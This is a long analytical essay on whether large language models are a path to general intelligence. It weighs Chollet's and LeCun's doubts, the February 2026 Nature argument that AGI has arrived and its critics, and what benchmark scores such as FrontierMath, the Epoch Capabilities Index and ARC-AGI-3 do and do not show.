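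Five to ten years is hard to believe if it refers to time already lost. ChatGPT was about a year and a half old at the time, so even if every researcher had abandoned every alternative on the day of its release, they would have lost only that much work. To get to five or ten years, Chollet has to assume that the distraction would last, or that the lost ideas and careers would take a long time to replace. LeCun had a similar worry as late as January 2026, when he warned that the emphasis on LLMs could stall the development of genuinely intelligent systems, according to NYU (2026). But investors have since given him more than a billion dollars to try something else, so LLMs haven't taken all the attention and money.

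Chollet's position was also less negative than the word "off-ramp" suggests. The system he proposed instead would use deep learning for intuition and common sense. When Patel suggested that LLMs covered the earliest part of the spectrum toward AGI, Chollet replied, "I think so." He also agreed that the field would quite possibly be on track for AGI if a model solved 80% of his puzzles within a year, though he wanted a model that hadn't been trained to anticipate them.

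Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on those puzzles, using a very large amount of computing power. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Chollet called this a surprising and important jump and said everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. Pixel Magazine reports that after Astra's results in September 2026, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier.

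This fits poorly with the setback claim. If LLMs led away from general intelligence, it would be odd for a better LLM to bring it closer. Chollet could still argue that another approach would have been faster, and his complaint about secrecy stands whether or not LLMs work.

He is still pursuing a different approach through his company, Ndea, which is trying to replace the foundations of deep learning with a method that looks for the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. Such a system might need much less data and generalize better. Summify's machine-written summary of a March 2026 podcast puts the chance of success at around 10–15%. He seems to me to be betting that a better method exists, which he could do without thinking the current one is hopeless.

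### What a successor would inherit

Suppose that LLMs do need replacing. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the replacement would probably be a close relative. He pictures AI research as a family tree:

- neural networks in the 1950s,
- networks with several layers in 1967,
- modern deep learning around 2010,
- the transformer (the design behind LLMs) in 2017,
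- chatbots in 2022,
- models that reason at length before answering in 2024.

The brain is a network of neurons, so Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, and probably deep learning too. He notes that LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning without LLMs, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Both would build on deep learning rather than restart AI research from where it stood in the 1950s.

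I think this is a good reply to anyone who says that AI research as a whole has got nowhere, but it is a weaker defense of LLMs. If LeCun is right, the last work that his world models and today's chatbots both build on dates from before 2017. That shared work would count as progress toward general intelligence, but LLMs, which account for most of the celebrated results, could still be a side branch.

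Alexander also estimates how long a new branch might take, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough of some size, one version of the rule gives a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) that the next one will take more than *t* more years. The median wait is then *a* years, and there is a 25% chance that it will be less than *a*/3. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for a breakthrough as big is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For a breakthrough as big as deep learning, the median is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

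These numbers reflect how little we know, because the rule behind them uses no information about AI. The next big breakthrough also might not be the one AGI needs. Still, the numbers show that "LLMs aren't enough" is a weak reason to be confident that AGI is far away.

The resources built up during the LLM years are a better argument for counting those years as progress toward general intelligence. Alexander points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and that a new method could use computing power that companies have already assembled. He also expects AI systems to speed up research. Neither argument requires the new method to closely resemble an LLM.

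How much carries over depends on the successor, though. AMI's world models would run on much the same chips as LLMs, but they would need video and other sensory data more than text. Ndea's method doesn't use gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeated small adjustments, so chips that suit neural networks may suit it less well. Help with research carries over best, because a system that writes good code can write it for LeCun's experiments as easily as for OpenAI's.

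### Not enough, or no use?

In a survey of 475 AI researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. People often cite this result in support of the dead-end view, but it shows only that most of these researchers thought current methods would probably not be enough. They could also have thought that the same methods would provide nearly all of what AGI needs.

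Neural networks show how easily people confuse the two ideas. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest version could never learn some important things.

The easiest example is exclusive or, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single artificial neuron multiplies the inputs by weights *w₁* and *w₂*, adds a constant *b*, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. To get 0 when both inputs are 0, *b* must be zero or less. To get 1 when only one input is 1, both *w₁* + *b* and *w₂* + *b* must be above zero. Adding those two gives *w₁* + *w₂* + 2*b* > 0, so *w₁* + *w₂* + *b* is greater than −*b*, which is at least zero. The neuron therefore wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are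 1, and no amount of training can fix this.

This was about as conclusive as a demonstration that a method isn't sufficient can be. Many researchers took it as a reason to give up on neural networks altogether, and most of the field's money and attention went to symbolic AI. But a network with an extra layer between input and output can easily represent exclusive or, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized an effective way to train such layers. Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s and came back for good after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AlexNet learned from over a million labelled photographs and ran on graphics chips developed mainly for video games.

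Minsky and Papert were right about the simple perceptron, but it did contribute something, since every LLM still learns by adjusting connections, which was Rosenblatt's basic idea. Nobody in 1969 could have established that the idea would lead to LLMs by looking at what perceptrons could do, because that depended on later discoveries and on chips that people had yet to invent for another purpose.

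I chose this example because the method came back, but many abandoned methods never do. The hand-written rules of symbolic AI seem to have contributed very little to LLMs. LeCun could be right that LLMs belong with such methods. But LLMs can help researchers look for whatever replaces them, which neither the perceptron nor hand-written rules could do.

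## What is the case that general intelligence has already arrived?

LeCun, Marcus and Chollet all think LLMs lack something, though they disagree about what it is. But in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both also profit from the claim. The academic case that AGI has arrived is older and much more careful.

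### The claims of 2023

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one, they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on top. The researchers thought the model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI.

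Few people denied that GPT-4 gave such answers. They disagreed about how it produced them because outsiders couldn't inspect the training data to check whether a puzzle was new to the model. One reason for doubt, described in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, was that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. People also disagreed about what success on a wide range of tasks would show. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares this to an old argument among psychologists about what success on many different tests reveals about general intelligence.

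Later that year Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford dropped the word "incomplete". Their Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared LLMs to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but could follow loops and conditional instructions, which made it the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were better but no more general. Because LLMs could likewise do things nobody had trained them to do, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded that AI had already achieved generality and only had to improve. Agüera y Arcas hasn't changed his mind. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes him as saying, "We got AGI when we started to have language."

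The comparison usefully separates breadth from skill, but generality has an exact meaning for computers. With enough time and memory, ENIAC could have run any program that a modern computer runs. Nobody has shown anything similar for LLMs, and a chatbot from 2023 would probably not have proved the Riemann hypothesis even after running for a thousand years. Deutsch also thinks that general intelligence comes in a single jump, and that the jump hasn't happened.

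### The argument in Nature

The fullest defence of the arrival view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment that Nature published in February 2026 by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who between them work in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires breadth, meaning abilities in areas like mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They don't think an exact threshold exists and rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

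The argument depends largely on what they say general intelligence does not require. Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists four things: being perfect, covering every subject, working like a human mind and surpassing human ability. The standard is therefore an individual person, and Chen says that if individual people have general intelligence, current LLMs do too. This standard is much easier to meet than Hassabis's definition, which requires the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists and would disqualify almost everyone alive.

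They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In February they argued that the leading LLMs had reached the expert level. They didn't think general intelligence required the superhuman level, since hardly any people reach it.

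Critics first attacked the definition. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, calls it circular, because a cognitive task is usually understood as one that takes intelligence. Listing the tasks could fix that. The words "almost all" would be harder to fix, because the share of tasks LLMs can do depends on how finely one divides up what people do. LLMs can do nearly all of them if every kind of exam question counts as a task, but a much smaller share if every household chore that takes some thought counts too. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI may have it in one sense and not in another.

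### Has AI now reached the superhuman level?

Since February, AI has been used to solve two famous open problems in mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that an unreleased model found the proof while Astra formalized and checked it, and warns against crediting one system with what several have done. In November Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with Alpöge guiding it. Very few mathematicians ever do anything comparable. AI has reached the superhuman level in mathematics, at least with human help, if solving a great open problem counts as revolutionary, but not if a revolution requires a new theory like relativity.

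The proofs weaken the critics' argument more than they strengthen the original case, which never depended on the superhuman level. When Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the Nature comment in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the AI proofs they had to explain were of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They argued that these proofs mostly showed an ability to search and recombine known techniques quickly, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. The argument about obscurity doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is famous. The critics could still say that Claude recombined known techniques, but mathematicians often do that too.

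However, a superhuman proof can't make up for missing evidence at lower levels of ability. With people it usually could, since anyone who can do research mathematics can do a child's homework. The Yale Review describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models are old now, but the general point holds. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, odd mistakes don't by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence, and excellent results on one type of task don't show that it has broad abilities. Practical reasoning is therefore the weakest part of the case for the expert level, because olympiad medals provide so little evidence of it.

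### Is behaviour enough?

Chen and colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, say that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem solving, and that we should do the same for machines. This is an inference to the best explanation. If someone answers hard, unfamiliar questions in many fields, intelligence explains it better than luck or a good memory does.

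Deutsch rejects behavioural tests because of his theory of knowledge, but one can reject them without sharing it. In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any typed test, and the only intelligence involved would belong to whoever wrote it. This shows that intelligent behaviour is not the same thing as intelligence, but behaviour could still be good evidence of intelligence, because no such table could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A program that fits in a data centre has to do something cleverer than look up the answer. Maudlin replied that the table's size doesn't matter, and that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without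 being so large. But his point about LLMs assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

His other argument is better. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit was grown, but not if the shopper knows that many people are making convincing fakes. Salvaggio (2026) similarly argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers build LLMs to produce the signs of thought that Chen and colleagues count as evidence. This seems right about conversation, because a machine trained on human writing would sound human whether or not it was intelligent. Fluency is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence in an LLM than it would be in an alien. The argument is much less convincing about work that someone can check. Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from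 one that codes, and the same is true of proofs.

Alfredo Vannacci took the argument further in a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind* (2026), which says that Chen and colleagues judge both people and LLMs as black boxes, by their outputs, although only people are black boxes. Intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do, because we don't fully know how human minds work, but we know how LLMs work because people built them to predict tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains LLMs' behaviour without any intelligence, so establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully account for.

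Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but no machine could ever meet this standard, because a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does. The same is presumably true of brains, and people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how brains work. "It predicts tokens" also explains little. It describes what training rewarded, much as "it helped our ancestors survive" describes what evolution rewarded, but neither explains how a network or a brain arrives at a particular proof. Bergen makes this point in Johnson's article, saying that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

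Feser doesn't think there is anything to infer. We know from stage magicians' methods that they only simulate magic, however good the show. He says computers likewise only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meaning. But neurons also respond only to physical signals, so the argument rules out human intelligence too, unless something about the human mind isn't physical. On his view, a better performance would only be a better simulation, so nothing an AI system did could count as evidence against him.

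Quattrociocchi and colleagues also stress that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Their first example is an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. But we can tell from behaviour that pigeons aren't general intelligences, by giving them almost any other task. In the second example, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. Their final verdicts often matched, but people tended to withhold judgement when the evidence was thin, while the models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was stated in the input. Knowing when you don't know is a large part of practical reasoning, so this is a serious point against the February claim. It is also the kind of behavioural evidence that Chen and colleagues ask for.

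None of the four authors replied in the discussion at Daily Nous, and nobody identified as one of them replied at Leiter Reports, another philosophy blog where the comment was argued over at length. They don't seem to have published an answer to the letters in Nature either. According to the abstract of Chen's Osher Lifelong Learning Institute talk, *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, experts' denials are "part conceptual, part emotional, and part commercial". That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer Vannacci or Maudlin.

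### Patterns, goals, bodies and slow learning

Chen and colleagues replied in advance to ten objections, with mixed success. Their strongest reply is to the "stochastic parrot" objection, which says that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one reader made much the same argument as Chollet, that LLMs can interpolate between examples they have seen but fail when they extrapolate beyond them. The reader gave original proofs as an example of extrapolation and saw no reason to expect any from LLMs, a prediction that proved wrong in less than a year.

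Another reader had already explained why the distinction is hard to draw. If a new example has a 95% chance of falling within the range of the training data on each feature, and the features are independent, it has only about a 0.6% chance of falling within the range on all of 100 features. Nearly everything an LLM does with new input is extrapolation by that measure. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also cites growing evidence that LLMs generalize beyond their training data. LLMs may still do worse as material becomes less familiar, but that is a matter of degree and is also true of people.

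The objection about agency is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A reader at Leiter Reports replied that nobody specifies the task in an open-ended situation, so a general intelligence has to work out what is worth doing. If the user always does this, the reader argued, the user is the one with general intelligence. At Daily Nous, Will Conner called it plausible that a system must be able to form new goals in novel situations to count as generally intelligent, and found Chen and colleagues' reply far too quick.

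The oracle argument was too quick, because an oracle only answers questions and many cognitive tasks, such as running a project, involve much more than that. But the objection confuses choosing an ultimate aim with setting the intermediate goals needed to reach it. An employee told to "make this shop profitable" didn't choose that aim, yet needs a great deal of intelligence to decide what to do on Monday morning. A system that couldn't set such intermediate goals would not be general. LLMs increasingly can, and Astra was given no instructions for the unfamiliar games it played, so it had to infer the aim of each one. LLMs lack aims of their own, but a person who only ever worked toward other people's aims would still be intelligent.

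Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. They point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his mind. But Hawking grew up with a working body, so his case shows that a person can keep their intelligence without movement, not that they can acquire it that way. Daniel Story found a deeper problem in that Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body anthropocentric yet define AGI by the tasks humans can do, so an intelligent alien might not meet their definition.

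They would have done better to ask which abilities a system without a body lacks. Leiter's readers discussed one candidate. When someone asked several LLMs to draw a possum and label its parts, they drew it well but placed the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. One reader thought this was an engineering problem that companies would fix within one to three years. That may be right, but Astra's poor performance on Humanity's Sixth Sense means that a large gap in visual common sense remained well after February. A person blind from birth can have general intelligence and still fail a test about pictures, but that person learns where an animal's ears are in some other way.

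The weakest reply concerns how efficiently LLMs learn. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while LLMs need vast amounts of text, and *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes them as still far behind people in this respect. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but general intelligence includes the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, and someone who needed ten years for every new game would have much less of it.

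A better reply would be that a system can learn quickly after training, as Astra did with its unfamiliar games. This doesn't satisfy Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher who told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the whole internet. But people would also fail Bach's test, because he expects such a system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better.

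## Do rising test scores show progress?

The unfamiliar games that Astra learned to play are one benchmark among dozens. Scores on most benchmarks start low, climb quickly and then reach saturation, the point at which the best systems all score so high that the benchmark no longer shows which is better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that saturation tends to take one to three years.

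FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was at the fast end of that range. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, put the best score at its launch in July 2025 at about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, 14 months after the test's launch, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 97.6% on a revised version, which left little room to measure further improvement.

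### From a score to an ability

A benchmark, like a school exam, is meant to sample a wider ability. People rarely dispute the scores, but the scores can be a misleading measure of that ability.

The simplest way for scores to rise without progress is for the answers to leak. A model that saw the questions during training may be remembering the answers rather than solving the problems. FrontierMath came under this suspicion because OpenAI paid for it and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see (seven) and 55% of those it couldn't (eleven). These are too few problems to prove much, but the difference is the opposite of what leaked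 answers would produce.

ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, gives more cause for worry. It measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may have read about old flaws in training, so OpenAI also built a version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that and Sol 5.5%. The new flaws may just be harder to exploit, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. But Astra's perfect score clearly didn't mean it could exploit any flaw it was given. Astra's score was about seven times Sol's on the new flaws, compared with 1.3 times on the old ones. The old test therefore exaggerated both models' ability and, if anything, hid some of the improvement between them.

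Developers can also train a model for a test without seeing the test itself. If they know the format, they can produce thousands of similar questions and train the model on those. The model does get better at that kind of question, but it may improve little at anything else.

The deepest problem is construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is named for. FrontierMath is a good test of solving hard mathematical problems, because success on it coincided with success on problems whose answers no model could have been trained on. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. The Riemann proof followed in November, from a different company's model.

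FrontierMath is much weaker as a test of general intelligence, because every question is about mathematics. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, and Epoch AI has a method that provides evidence on whether the same is true of AI models.

### Many tests on one scale

When one benchmark saturates, researchers move to a harder one, which leaves no continuous record of scores. A model from 2020 would score zero on FrontierMath, and a model from 2026 would get nearly everything right on a test from 2020, so neither test shows how far apart the two models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to put results from different benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which borrows from the statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different exams.

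Each model *m* gets one number for its capability, *C*ₘ. Each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty, *D*_b, and a slope, *α*_b, which is high if its questions are all about equally hard. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These covered under a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but they overlapped enough to link all the models and benchmarks.

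One study found that the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, the best score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3 would be about 4%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 96% in successive years. Someone watching only this test would think they saw a breakthrough in the middle and stagnation at the end, although the models had improved at the same rate throughout. The shape of any single benchmark's curve, including FrontierMath's, is therefore weak evidence about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

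The method assumes that a single number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false but works better than one might expect. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, the single number accounts for about 81% of the variation. The prediction errors vary systematically by developer. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves recognizing places in images, while Google's tended to do the reverse.

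The measured abilities of models largely rise together. That is some evidence for a general factor, like the one psychologists infer from correlations among people's test results. But the abilities could also rise together because every company works on everything that benchmarks measure, so newer models are better at all of it. The index can also only include abilities that somebody has turned into a benchmark. Its selection leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight.

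Equal steps on the index also need not be equal gains in capability. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Replacing every capability and difficulty by its exponential, so that *C*′ = e^*C* and *D*′ = e^*D*, turns the formula into *C*′^*α*/(*C*′^*α* + *D*′^*α*), which predicts exactly the same scores. Steady progress of 0.55 units a year on the old scale becomes growth of 73% a year on the new one, with each year's gain larger than the last. Both scales fit the data equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

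The published index uses yet another scale, which, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), is set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The index is good evidence that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 across a wide range of tests, and it can show whether improvement has sped up or slowed down. But because no score on the scale stands for general intelligence, the index cannot show that AI is, say, 70% of the way to AGI, which is the kind of measurement the gradual-progress view requires.

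### Skill bought with data

François Chollet thinks that most benchmarks measure the wrong quantity. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by building in knowledge or giving it enough practice. The system might then play a game brilliantly but be unable to learn anything else. In his view, skill is a product of intelligence, and measuring intelligence requires accounting for how much built-in knowledge and practice a system needed to acquire the skill.

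In words, a system is intelligent to the extent that it efficiently turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills, over some range of tasks, with more credit for skills that lie further from its experience. In symbols, leaving out most of the subscripts, it is

*I* = Avg[*w* · Σ *p* · *GD*/(*P* + *E*)].

The average is over the tasks in the scope, and *w* is the value of reaching a given skill level at each. The sum is over the possible courses of training that would bring the system to that level, each with probability *p*. *GD* is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that the simplest account of the training examples leaves out. *P* is priors, the share of the solution that was in the system from the start, and *E* is experience, the relevant information the system received during training.

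Suppose two pupils reach the same standard at a game. *GD* is 0.6 and *P* is 0.2 for both, but *E* is 0.4 for the first pupil and 2.8 for the second, who had to hear everything many times. The first scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.6/(0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2, so on this measure the first is five times as intelligent as the second, even though they play equally well.

Nobody can calculate *I* for a real system. Chollet defines these quantities by the length of the shortest program for a certain job, and no general procedure can find that length. The result also depends on when we start counting experience. If we start before an LLM's training, the trillions of tokens count as experience and the model looks very unintelligent. If we start afterwards, what the model learned from them counts as a prior. The formula still penalizes the model for having that knowledge, but not for learning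 it inefficiently.

The definition also has a narrower problem. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiently is one way to show intelligence. That seems right, since someone who lost the ability to form new memories would acquire almost no new skills but might still reason very well about a problem in front of them. Chollet still has a strong argument that learning is a large part of general intelligence and that ordinary benchmarks miss it.

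### The puzzles that gave way

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, was Chollet's practical substitute for the formula. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorizing old rules shouldn't help. To hold priors equal, Chollet based the rules only on ideas that nearly everyone picks up in early childhood, such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside.

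Scores on ARC-AGI stayed low for an unusually long time. In a 2020 contest, the winner got about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs grew enormously over the next four years but still did badly until the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored far higher. ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. According to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, ten times as long as for the originals.

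The best AI systems came close to solving ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release. The winning entry in the annual contest scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize in 2026. Entries have to run offline, so these are mostly small, specialized systems. Commercial models also improved, from a best score of 37.6% in late 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025) to Astra's 95.0%.

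Chollet's argument implies that people will find a way to raise scores through training even on this test, and ARC Prize believes they did. Because a program can check the answers, a developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, train it on the reasoning behind the correct solutions, and repeat this millions of times. The new puzzles in the test will then always be similar to some that the model was trained on. While testing Google's Gemini 3, ARC Prize's researchers noticed that it referred to colours by the right code numbers, such as 3 for green, although their prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. Its training data must have included a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't show that anyone set out to beat the test.

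The cheap solvers give another reason to doubt that rising scores show progress. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC's own puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) reports 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with no neural network, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Nobody thinks either program is close to general intelligence, so a program can get a middling ARC score with almost none of it.

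Vakde's result can also support Chollet. A network that gets 44% after about a thousand puzzles has gained a fair amount of skill from very little experience, which is what Chollet's definition rewards. Vakde thinks the benchmark is still unsaturated for anyone who wants to measure learning from little data and is willing to leave out LLMs. The published scores record how many puzzles a system solved, but not how much training it needed.

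### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to close that gap in the measurement. It has 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player is told which moves are available but not what they do or how to win. Only 25 of the games are public, and ARC Prize made the private ones harder and deliberately different so that practising on the public games would help little.

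The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI system needs *a*, the system earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%, so blind trial and error earns almost nothing. Later levels count for more. In ARC Prize's terms, the score measures how efficiently a player turns information from the game into a working strategy, which is the idea behind *E* in the formula.

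ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the starting position as 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI. What happened next was very fast.

| Reported | System | Official or standard setup | With a provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
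| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The provider adapter is a harness that keeps more of a model's earlier work.

### How good were the humans?

"Humans score 100%" means that at least two people out of roughly ten finished each game, since ARC Prize kept only those games, not that a typical person would score 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. The listed results add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. The testers were members of the public in San Francisco, with a single try at each game.

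The LessWrong user momom2 called the original headline "basically p-hacking", because ARC Prize chose games and a scoring rule that guaranteed high human scores and penalized anything below them. This is a fair criticism of the headline. The squared formula pushes low scores lower, and ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions, by which point finishing the level would earn only 4%. A chart showing people at 100% and machines at 0.26% made the difference look more clear-cut than it was.

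But the same choices make Astra's result more impressive. The human baseline for each level includes only people who finished it, so on nearly every level Astra beat the median successful player, rather than the median of everyone tested.

The score counts actions, but not thinking time or money. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. If that paid for one attempt at each of the 55 games in the set, each attempt cost around $340. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $130 for a session of roughly nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, so a human attempt cost roughly $17. Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people do, but by this estimate each attempt cost about twenty times as much. ARC Prize's paper calls the decision to measure every resource by counting actions "opinionated", and it is, but the difference in money is the part of the comparison most likely to change soon.

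### Does the credit belong to the model or the software?

ARC Prize had a good reason to be strict about harnesses at first. In early tests, researchers built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence behind the high score had come from the researchers. ARC Prize decided that official scores would use no special harness, reasoning that a real AGI wouldn't need such help.

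By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but had scored 7.8% on games that a fair number of untrained people could finish. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called the score scandalous. Together, the two results looked like clear evidence of exceptional specialized ability without general ability.

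OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the low score to the official setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI changed two general settings, one that retains the reasoning and one that condenses it when the conversation gets long. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. Low scores can therefore mislead as easily as high ones. The 7.8% partly reflected the repeated loss of the model's reasoning rather than the limits of LLMs.

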